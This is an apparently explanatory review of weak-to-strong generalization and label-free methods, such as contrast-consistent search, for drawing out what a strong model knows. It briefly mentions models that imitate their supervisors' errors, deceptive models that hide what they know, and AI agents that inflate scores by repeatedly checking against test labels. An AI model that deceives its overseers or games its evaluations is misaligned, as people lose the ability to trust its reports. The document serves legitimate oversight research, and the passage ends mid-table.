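# Salience, naturalness and consistency as label-free criteria for choosing how a strong model generalizes

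## Why weak labels leave a strong model several concepts to learn

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want. People supply much of the guidance for this second stage by writing example answers, marking answers right or wrong, or picking the better of two. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which they cannot do on some tasks. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, for example, no reviewer can reliably judge whether the code is safe to run. Some of the reviewer's labels will be wrong, and it is then unclear what a capable model will learn from them.

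The *weak supervisor* is the person or smaller model that labels the examples. The *strong model* is more capable at the task, and the supervisor hopes to draw out its knowledge. The *intended concept* is the property the supervisor wants the strong model's answers to track, such as truth or helpfulness. The labels are meant to identify this concept, but when some of them are wrong, they also fit other concepts. The strong model may learn to give true answers, or it may become a *supervisor simulator*, which predicts what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. It may instead learn a feature that merely correlates with both the truth and the supervisor's answers, such as the length of an answer.

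### A hundred questions

Suppose a supervisor marks 100 answers as correct or incorrect, and 70 of the marks are right. The table compares rules the strong model could learn from these marks. The figures for the third rule are invented but possible.

| Rule | Agrees with the supervisor's labels | Agrees with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Give the answer the supervisor would give | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
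| Mark long answers as correct | 80 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

The true answer ranks last by fit to the labels, and also by loss, the quantity that training lowers. For yes-or-no labels, the loss is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the supervisor's label. A model that follows the second rule with 99% confidence has a loss of about 0.01. One that follows the first rule with 99% confidence has a high loss on each of the 30 disagreements, which brings its average to about 1.39. Lowering its confidence in the true answer to 70% every time reduces the loss to 0.61, the lowest it can reach. Even an imperfect simulator that predicts only 75 of the supervisor's 100 labels fits them better than the truth does.

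Collecting more labels of the same kind does not change the ranking, and may make matters worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained to fit the weak labels on unlimited data should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. In practice, training is short and starts from a pretrained model, which can learn some rules much more easily than others. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that pretraining is essential. Across hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two model families, students began to outperform their weak supervisors only once pretraining was far enough along.

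The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. If the 30 wrong labels are random, no general rule predicts them, so the model can't fit the labels better than the truth does without memorizing individual questions. Burns and colleagues tested this on a set of science questions. They first built weak supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student. The student could reproduce these supervisors' mistakes exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than they were. They then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels. Human errors are unlikely to be random, because people misjudge difficult questions and fall for fluent answers, and a strong model can learn these patterns.

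The third row of the table is one example of a large family of rules. In a well-known example from image recognition, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student outperforms its supervisor despite such correlations, using a simplified mathematical model of regression on fixed features. The result depends on the share of untypical cases, such as cows on sand. Given enough labels, the student always outperforms its supervisor if that share is the same in the data that trained the supervisor and in the data the supervisor labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve on its supervisor however many labels it gets.

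### How researchers read and steer a model

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and compares it with a threshold. In effect, it measures how far the activations lie along one direction. Researchers normally fit a probe to labelled examples, but some methods find the direction without labels. One such method uses the first *principal component*, the direction along which a collection of activations varies most. Researchers hope that this variation reflects the concept of interest.

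Neither probing nor prompting changes the model. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction, while a *few-shot* prompt also includes a few worked examples with answers. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on new examples, which changes the model's internal parameters. The selection problem arises for all of these methods when the labels are partly wrong, since a probe or a few-shot prompt built on the supervisor's labels can pick up the supervisor's habits too.

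### The weak-to-strong setup and its yardstick

Nobody can yet observe people supervising a model that far exceeds them at everything, so Burns and colleagues proposed a stand-in in which a small model plays the part of the human. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels and let it label fresh examples. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels, mistakes and all. Finally they fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling for what it could have achieved. This gives three accuracies, which they combine into the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

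$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after weak training} - \text{accuracy of the weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor. A strong model that perfectly imitated its supervisor, errors included, would have a PGR of 0.

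One of their smaller experiments shows how PGR is calculated. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a linear probe on the activations of DINO, a newer vision model pretrained without category labels. The probe reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore gained 7.6 points over AlexNet out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.42.

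Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 standard language datasets, plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than a fifth of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, it usually recovered only about a tenth. They also made imitation trivially easy by including the supervisor's answer in every question. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The strong model's capability and the labels' accuracy had not changed, so the drop must come from which rule the training selected.

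PGR can also fall below zero, which means the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happens when the data in use differs in character from the training data.

Later work has improved on the 2023 figures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude search for better training methods on a chat-preference task with small models. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. However, they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and each score drew on the test set's correct labels, so such scoring would be impossible for a task that people cannot check. One of the leading methods also improved a production-scale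 model's result by only half a point, which is within the noise.

### Three properties that need no correct labels

Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to measure every accuracy in the formula. Many ordinary training decisions also depend on them, including when to stop. Burns and colleagues found that students often improve at first and later absorb the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment, which they could identify only by looking at correct labels, raised PGR on the language datasets by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. A supervisor facing a task beyond human judgement would need another way to choose the stopping point and everything else.

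Burns and colleagues therefore suggested describing the intended concept by *unsupervised properties*, which a researcher can measure without correct labels. Their reasoning was that the strong model should already understand the task, so that the supervisor needs only to single out the right concept from among those the model has. They listed three:

1. The intended generalization should be able to disagree with the weak supervision where that supervision is wrong. They thought that one of their own training methods, which strengthens the model's confidence in its own predictions, might capture this.
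2. It should be "natural" or "salient" to the model. For example, drawing it out should not require changing the model very much.
3. It should be consistent. This covers basic logic, such as not calling a statement and its negation both true, and also more demanding checks across many prompts, such as cross-examination.

They offered these as a starting point and asked for others. The first property does little by itself to identify the truth. In the example of the hundred questions, the true answers are only one of about 3 × 10²⁵ sets of answers that differ from the labels in exactly 30 places. Selection therefore depends mostly on salience and consistency.

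Salience is the harder of those two to define. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. The model can recognize the word "sun", but nothing in its notion of a good poem singles out that word. The researchers deliberately chose a concept that was not salient. For concepts that matter, researchers must decide whether to measure salience by how little the model must change, how well a linear probe can read the concept, or how readily a prompt brings it out. These measures may disagree. Burns and colleagues left "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" as a question for future work.

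If some such property did pick out the intended concept, it would help most on tasks that people judge poorly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also asked models to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A model trained on labels it had generated itself was right 80% of the time, as often as one trained on the correct labels. The researchers could check this because the bloggers had stated their gender. In the cases that motivate this research, no correct answers are available to check against. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways no human would notice. A method that picked out the wrong concept there would still produce confident verdicts, and the error might stay hidden until it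 did serious damage.

There is also a limit in principle to what can be learned from unlabelled data. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied the related question of which weak supervisors a simple linear student should learn from. They constructed two situations with the same inputs, supervisors' answers and trained students, but a different hidden truth. The student trained on the first supervisor's answers is worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other, and no procedure that uses only the unlabelled data can distinguish the two. The result does not carry over directly to concepts inside a language model, but any label-free criterion faces the same difficulty, because something beyond the data must connect the measured property to the truth. For salience and consistency, that connection is an assumption about how pretrained models represent the world.

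### The positions in the debate

Burns and colleagues take the most optimistic position, that strong models probably have salient representations of the concepts people care about, so weak labels need only bring them out. A second position relies on logical consistency. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a 2022 method based on this idea, looks for a probe that gives confident, opposite verdicts when the same question is completed with "yes" and with "no". Others would also require answers to stay consistent under rewording and cross-examination. Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for a set of labels in which the model can infer each label from all the rest, subject to simple logical rules.

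The objection to all of these approaches is that too many concepts pass their tests. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can learn whether a statement matches the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of whether it is true, and Canavan and colleagues found similar failures in a wider range of methods. A compromise is to keep the unsupervised properties but add some trustworthy labels, typically from easier questions that people can still check.

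Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can define salience without already knowing the right answers. It also matters whether a prediction of the supervisor's answers would be as salient and consistent as the truth, and what a label-free method does when another feature is more prominent in the model than the intended one.

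## The case that the intended concept is already salient in the strong model

A model that can write complicated programs should also be able to recognize whether a program does what the user asked for. Burns and colleagues used this example to explain why they expected weak supervision to work at all. If pretraining has already taught the model the intended concept, even poor labels may be enough to single it out.

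In the previous section's example of a hundred marked answers, the true answers agree with 70 of the marks. A yes-or-no concept unrelated to the task would agree with about 50, and has roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching 70. So if the model has a few hundred prominent concepts to choose from, marks this accurate will almost certainly rule out all the unrelated ones. If every possible way of sorting the answers were a candidate, a vast number would match the marks as well as the truth does, and the marks couldn't distinguish the truth from them. The argument therefore depends on the candidates being few. Even then, the marks can't rule out a candidate that is related to them, such as the supervisor simulator.

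John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) had made a similar case for human values. Wentworth argued that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nobody could find the trees in it without a further rule for locating them. In neural networks trained only for prediction, by contrast, a single neuron or direction in the activations often responds to trees. If such a network represents human values as simply, a second round of training on poor labels could succeed by using that representation.

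Wentworth thought that poor labels might help if they were accurate enough to favour the intended concept but too noisy for the system to learn how people had produced them. He warned that labels meeting both conditions may not exist. He put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple representation of human values at about 70%. If they did, he put the chance that training would use that representation at only 10 to 20%.

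### Salience in the GPT-4 models

If a concept is prominent in a model, a short prompt should be enough to bring it out. In 2023 Burns and colleagues used seven of their language tasks to compare zero-shot prompts, prompts with five worked examples, and fine-tuning, all with correct labels. Each prompt described the task in a sentence or two; the one for science questions asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. Prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but in the largest models five examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so they can hardly have taught the model what a correct answer is. Nearly all of that knowledge must have come from pretraining, with some help from the wording of the prompt.

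Accuracy fell when the five labels came from a weak supervisor. Even so, the largest students did at least as well with five weak labels as with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning generally outperformed the five weak labels when Burns and colleagues also strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Strengthening a model's confidence in its predictions can help that much only if the predictions are already mostly right. The method made little difference or reduced performance on some datasets and where the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor.

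Burns and colleagues also tested whether weak labels would work better if the concept were first made more salient. They chose the chat-preference task, where plain weak training had done poorly. Earlier research had found that a language model trained to predict online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently, even without sentiment labels. Burns and colleagues similarly trained the student to predict the text of all the chatbot replies in the dataset, including those that people had ranked worst, without showing it the rankings. They then fine-tuned it on weak labels as before.

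This extra step raised PGR by about 10–20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, which requires correct labels, it raised PGR to 30–40%. Salience may not explain the whole gain, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned something new about what good replies look like.

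A third experiment measured how well a linear probe could read the intended concept from the model's final activations. The table gives average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks.

| Training of the strong model | Correct labels used for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | A linear probe | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | A linear probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | The fine-tuning itself | 82% |

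The pretrained model did not represent the tasks in a completely linear way, since full fine-tuning beat the probe by ten points. More surprisingly, fine-tuning the model on partly wrong labels before training the probe closed six of those ten points. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained model's own answers, so the activations contained some information about the truth that the answers did not. Burns and colleagues suggested first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then searching for it with a probe. Their own probe was trained on correct labels, so the experiment shows that a good direction exists but not how a supervisor without those labels would find it.

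### A student that had never seen the task

All of these language results have a possible weakness, which Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining data of the GPT-4 models very probably included simple science questions like those in the tests, with people's answers. A prompt may therefore only cue the model to reproduce a task that people performed in that data. Knowledge that no human has would not appear there, and might be much harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage improves the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning.

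Burns and colleagues designed the AlexNet experiment, used earlier to show how PGR is calculated, as a test without leakage. The DINO models learn from unlabelled images and cannot be prompted with a description of the task. The researchers fitted their probes on 40,000 images labelled by AlexNet and tested them on another 10,000. A second DINO model, with a different architecture from the one described earlier, reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Its PGR was 0.58, higher than the first model's.

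So the DINO models had formed usable representations of the categories although their training did not require it. This supports the premise of the salience argument, at least for concepts of this type. But the categories are kinds of animals and objects that anyone can see in the picture. People can't tell just by looking whether a long argument is sound or a program is safe to run.

### Why a model might share human concepts

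Burns and colleagues mention one general reason to expect salient concepts, Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as a combination of three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
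3. A wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Any system with limited capacity has to discard most of what it could observe. The argument is that noise makes the same details useless to every system, so different systems should end up keeping the same summaries. Gas molecules in a box collide so often that any record of their exact positions is soon lost, and only a few quantities, such as the total energy, remain useful for prediction. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but it can ignore the cat's individual hairs because their effects die out before they reach the mouse. An animal with quite different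 goals would have the same reason to ignore the hairs.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about part of this argument. It concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the predictions with a hidden variable of their own. The only requirement on these variables is that they account for everything the two parts have in common, so that anyone who knew the variable's value would learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The theorem states when Alice can be certain that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he happens to use. She can be certain exactly when each part on its own is enough to determine Λ:

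$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

If each part alone determines Λ, then Λ is information that the parts share, and Bob's variable must contain all such information. Conversely, Bob could use a complete description of either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice has no guarantee that it determines Λ unless she could compute Λ from either part alone. Temperature comes close to meeting this condition, because two distant samples of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature and measuring either one reveals it.

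The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes for each batch whether heads came up more often than tails. The two batches will usually give the same result, and on average the second result leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. By the theorem, an observer who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can work out the majority result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

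The theorem guarantees that the concept is some function of the model's internal variables, but that function could be far too complicated for a linear probe. It also assumes that both observers explain the two parts fully and make the same predictions about them, whereas a strong model is useful because it predicts some things better than its supervisor can. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are physical or statistical quantities, and the theorem does not show that truth or helpfulness meets its condition.

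### Evidence that models converge, and objections

The third claim of the hypothesis is the easiest to compare with experience. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have a short list of possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell also note that engineers can merge separately trained networks, and that Huh and colleagues concluded in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common representations. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that networks of different sizes and architectures learn remarkably similar representations, even from different data.

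A 2023 survey by Chan and colleagues found more mixed evidence. Image networks often develop matching circuits, and the chess program AlphaZero acquired concepts that human players use. But one of the first studies of the question, from 2014, found features that appeared in one network and not in others. In a 2023 study, networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. A 2019 study found that different training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently on later tasks. That result is the most troubling for a weak supervisor, who needs the model to generalize in one particular way.

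Chan and colleagues also criticized the lack of any major experiment on the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. Wentworth replied that he was still looking for the right theory and ran small experiments when they helped. His 2025 theorem with Lorell came from this theoretical work, but it does not establish whether real networks converge.

Where models do agree, it may be mostly because nearly all of today's models learn from text and images that people made, rather than because of anything in nature. This explanation supports the salience argument equally well for everyday human concepts. But it gives no reason to expect a clear representation of facts that no human has written about, which are the facts for which a supervisor would most need the strong model. Human writing also contains a lot of evidence about what people believe, so a model trained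 on it should represent common opinion as well as truth.

Another objection is that even people do not all use the same concepts. Some ancient cultures had no zero. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked their progress against a reference island that was sometimes imaginary, and Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that different minds may use different concepts from a common stock. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from very few examples.

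The hypothesis does rule out a continuous range of almost identical concepts. In Chan and colleagues' gear example, the gear's speed of rotation and its temperature are both natural concepts, but an arbitrary weighted sum of the two is not. This matters for weak supervision because rough labels can be enough to identify the right concept among a few very different ones, but not among thousands that differ only slightly.

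The concepts that matter most to a supervisor may be the least natural. A tree is a physical object, while ideas such as justice depend on human instincts and history. Wentworth answers that trees are messy products of evolution too, and "tree" is still a good summary of them. In his view, people have values in much the same way that trees have branching patterns. The comparison is plausible for broad features of what people want but less convincing for fine distinctions, such as between a reply that helps the user and one that the user likes.

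### Does truth have a direction?

Truth is easier to investigate than values, because researchers can write statements they know to be true or false. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such statements on six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They fitted four simple probes, three of them linear, to the activations that the statements produced in Llama models, then tested the probes on other kinds of text. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

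A probe might in theory learn to detect truth from activations that don't already represent it. To check for this, Bao and colleagues replaced the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model with random numbers. Four probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, whereas all four scored 1.0 with the pretrained parameters. The structure the probes detected therefore came from pretraining.

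Negation is a harder test, because a probe fitted to sentences like "Paris is in France" may have learned only that Paris and France belong together, and would then wrongly classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. In the smallest and oldest model, Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in two mid-sized models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

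Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the weaker models rather than to the probing methods, which earlier critics had blamed, because the choice of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that students outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a successful probe may be only slightly better than guessing.

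The remaining tests used Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted to single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three topics. The probes carried over to exam questions and trivia, and on the exam questions they generally did better than probes fitted to such questions directly. Wrong worked examples in the prompt hardly affected them. The practical benefit was moderate. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's answers were right. The best probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were right.

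The same probes could also detect whether an answer or a summary agreed with a passage in the prompt. This makes the direction look more general, but it also makes it less clear that the direction represents truth. When a passage contains a falsehood, an answer can agree with the passage or with the facts, and we can't tell from success on both kinds of test which one the probe's output would match.

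More recent theory suggests that such directions will be imperfect. *How are linear representations learned* (2026) studies how networks learn to arrange a concept so that it carries over to new conditions. Real networks seldom reach the perfect arrangement that simple theories predict, and their arrangement can get worse as well as better during training. In very wide networks, the nonlinear step in each layer also weakens the arrangement.

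It is also unclear whether the models use the truth direction when they produce answers. Experiments by Marks and Tegmark in 2023 suggested that they do, but Bao and colleagues did not test this. Bao and colleagues note that probes often pick up features that merely correlate with the intended one, and widely held belief is an obvious candidate for such a feature. Because language models learn largely by imitating human writing, they think their probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what most people accept. Their statements about cities and chemical symbols could not separate the two, because most people are right about such things.

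## The case for logical consistency as the mark of truth

Bao and colleagues needed to know which of their statements were true to fit their probes. A supervisor who doesn't know this can still use the rule that a statement and its negation are not both true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) built a search method on this rule in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments, on which Burns was also first author.

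Burns, Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text will tend to represent whatever helps prediction, and the truth of a statement often does. The model's answers are a poor guide to that representation, since training can teach a model to repeat people's mistakes. But the representation should still obey the rules of logic, and they expected few other features to do so. For instance, negating a statement reverses its truth value but leaves its topic unchanged. Searching the activations for a feature that obeys these rules might therefore find the model's representation of truth without labels.

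The argument depends on few features other than truth passing the consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary yes-or-no features of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss under the method.

### How contrast-consistent search works

In CCS, the researcher writes out each of a set of yes-or-no questions twice, with opposite answers. The *contrast pair* for "Are cats mammals?" is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true, the other is false, and they are otherwise almost identical. For film reviews, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word).

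The two texts in a pair differ most obviously in their last word, and a probe that detected only that word would give opposite answers on every pair without any information about cats. The next step, normalization, prevents this. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts the average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. The last word then no longer separates the two groups, but the difference between true and false remains, because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

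A linear probe turns the normalized activations $\tilde\phi(x)$ of a text $x$ into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here θ is a direction in the activations, *b* shifts the threshold, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only θ and *b*. If *p*⁺ is the output for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the output for the "No" text, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

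$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. Three pairs of outputs show why training needs both terms.

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
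|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by giving every text 0.5, or on the confidence loss alone by calling every text false. The sum of the two losses is lowest in the first row, where the probe's verdict is nearly definite and consistent.

The confidence loss favours low outputs for no good reason, a minor flaw that Farquhar and colleagues corrected. For example, the outputs 0.8 and 0.1 are the mirror image of 0.9 and 0.2, but their total loss is 0.02 instead of 0.05. The corrected version takes the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives both pairs the same loss.

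Burns, Ye and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. To answer a question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

### The original results

The 2022 experiments tested six language models, all small by today's standards, on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. The main comparison was with calibrated zero-shot prompting, in which the researchers shifted the model's threshold until it gave each answer half the time. The table shows average accuracy in per cent and leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

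| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Linear probe with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat prompting by four points on average, although T5 alone contributed more than half of that gain. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. Probes trained on the correct labels did 12.5 points better than CCS, so the activations contained much more information about the right answers than CCS recovered.

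Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried to separate what a model represents from what it outputs. They put absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The absurd answers had little effect on the other models. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, which weakens the evidence that it was imitating falsehoods. The extra text may simply have confused it. CCS also kept its accuracy only with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

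A test on DeBERTa is more persuasive. The researchers used a version trained only to fill in missing words and gave it complete product reviews, so its outputs were unlikely to show whether a review was positive or negative. A classifier built from those outputs was 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate. CCS probes also transferred between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately.

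None of these experiments tested a deliberately deceptive model, the case that most concerned Burns, Ye and colleagues. They also pointed out that CCS can work only if the model evaluates the truth of the particular text it is given, and that nobody knows exactly when models do this. In 2025, Wen and colleagues found that on newer models CCS scored 10 to 28 points lower than their own label-free method on three benchmarks.

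### Which side of the probe means true

Training with the CCS loss sorts texts into two groups but does not determine which group is the true one. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does the same probe with its outputs reversed. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups against the correct answers and reported the better score, which a supervisor without those answers could not do.

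Choosing the better of two opposite readings also raises the scores of poor probes, since the better one never scores below 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that even probes with random parameters score above 50%, and recommends them as the baseline.

Negation treats true and false alike, so it can't show which of the probe's two groups is the true one, but the word "and" can. Burns, Ye and colleagues suggested taking two statements that the probe puts in different groups, such as "cats are mammals" and "grass is blue", and joining them. One must be false, so "cats are mammals and grass is blue" is false, and whichever group it falls into is the false group. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which identifies the true group. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.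 The method depends on the probe classifying compound sentences correctly, and later experiments found that probes did this more reliably for "and" than for "or".

The method may also rely on correct answers through the choice of questions. The 2022 datasets contained equal numbers of questions with each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that an unequal split can make the method fail. Normalization may be one reason. If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the average "Yes" text is mostly true, and subtracting it removes much of what the probe is meant to find. With true counted as +1 and false as −1, the variance of truth among the "Yes" texts is 1 in a balanced set but only 0.36 in the 90% set. A supervisor who doesn't know the answers can't easily balance the dataset.

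### How much work the consistency loss does

The 2022 paper includes a simpler method without a consistency loss. It subtracts the normalized "No" activations from the normalized "Yes" activations for each question, then takes the first principal component of these differences. Questions whose differences point one way along this component get one answer, and the rest get the other. This method averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS.

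Emmons based an objection on this in 2023. He calculated that standard methods of this kind are 97–98% as accurate as CCS, and concluded that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues largely agreed after their own experiments, in which CCS and the principal component made similar predictions. Emmons's percentage slightly overstates the similarity, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. On the paper's figures, the principal component gains 20.1 points over guessing, which is 95% of the 21.2 points that CCS gains.

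If Emmons is right, the results support salience more than consistency. Writing two texts that differ only in their last word and their truth, and then subtracting the effect of the last word, makes truth the most prominent remaining difference. The principal component captures that difference.

However, the simpler method also rewards consistency, as EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, showed with a short derivation. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, each with an average of zero after normalization. The principal component is the direction that maximizes the variance of *a* − *b*:

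$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b) = \operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

The first two terms are large when texts lie far from the centre, so they play a similar role to the confidence loss. The last term adds to the total when one of *a* and *b* is high and the other is low, which is a form of negation consistency. The close match between the two methods therefore shows only that CCS is one of several ways to include consistency, not that consistency is irrelevant.

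*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tests the two loss terms more directly by removing one at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on five datasets where CCS worked well. Complete CCS averaged between 87% and 100% accuracy. With only the confidence loss, accuracy was still 81–100%, but with only the consistency loss it fell to 60–70%. Other ways of stopping the probe from settling on 0.5 for every input, such as fixing the length of θ, did not make up for the missing confidence loss.

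The confidence loss must therefore do more than prevent that trivial solution. Schouten and Bloem found that it also pulls the probe towards the directions along which activations vary most. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, every output is close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1, so the probe is consistent but its consistency is meaningless. Schouten and Bloem concluded that a probe should be consistent relative to how much the activations vary, meaning that the sum of a pair's two positions along the direction should be small compared with the positions themselves.

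They then compared CCS with the principal component at the answer word and at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the CCS figures are medians over many training runs.

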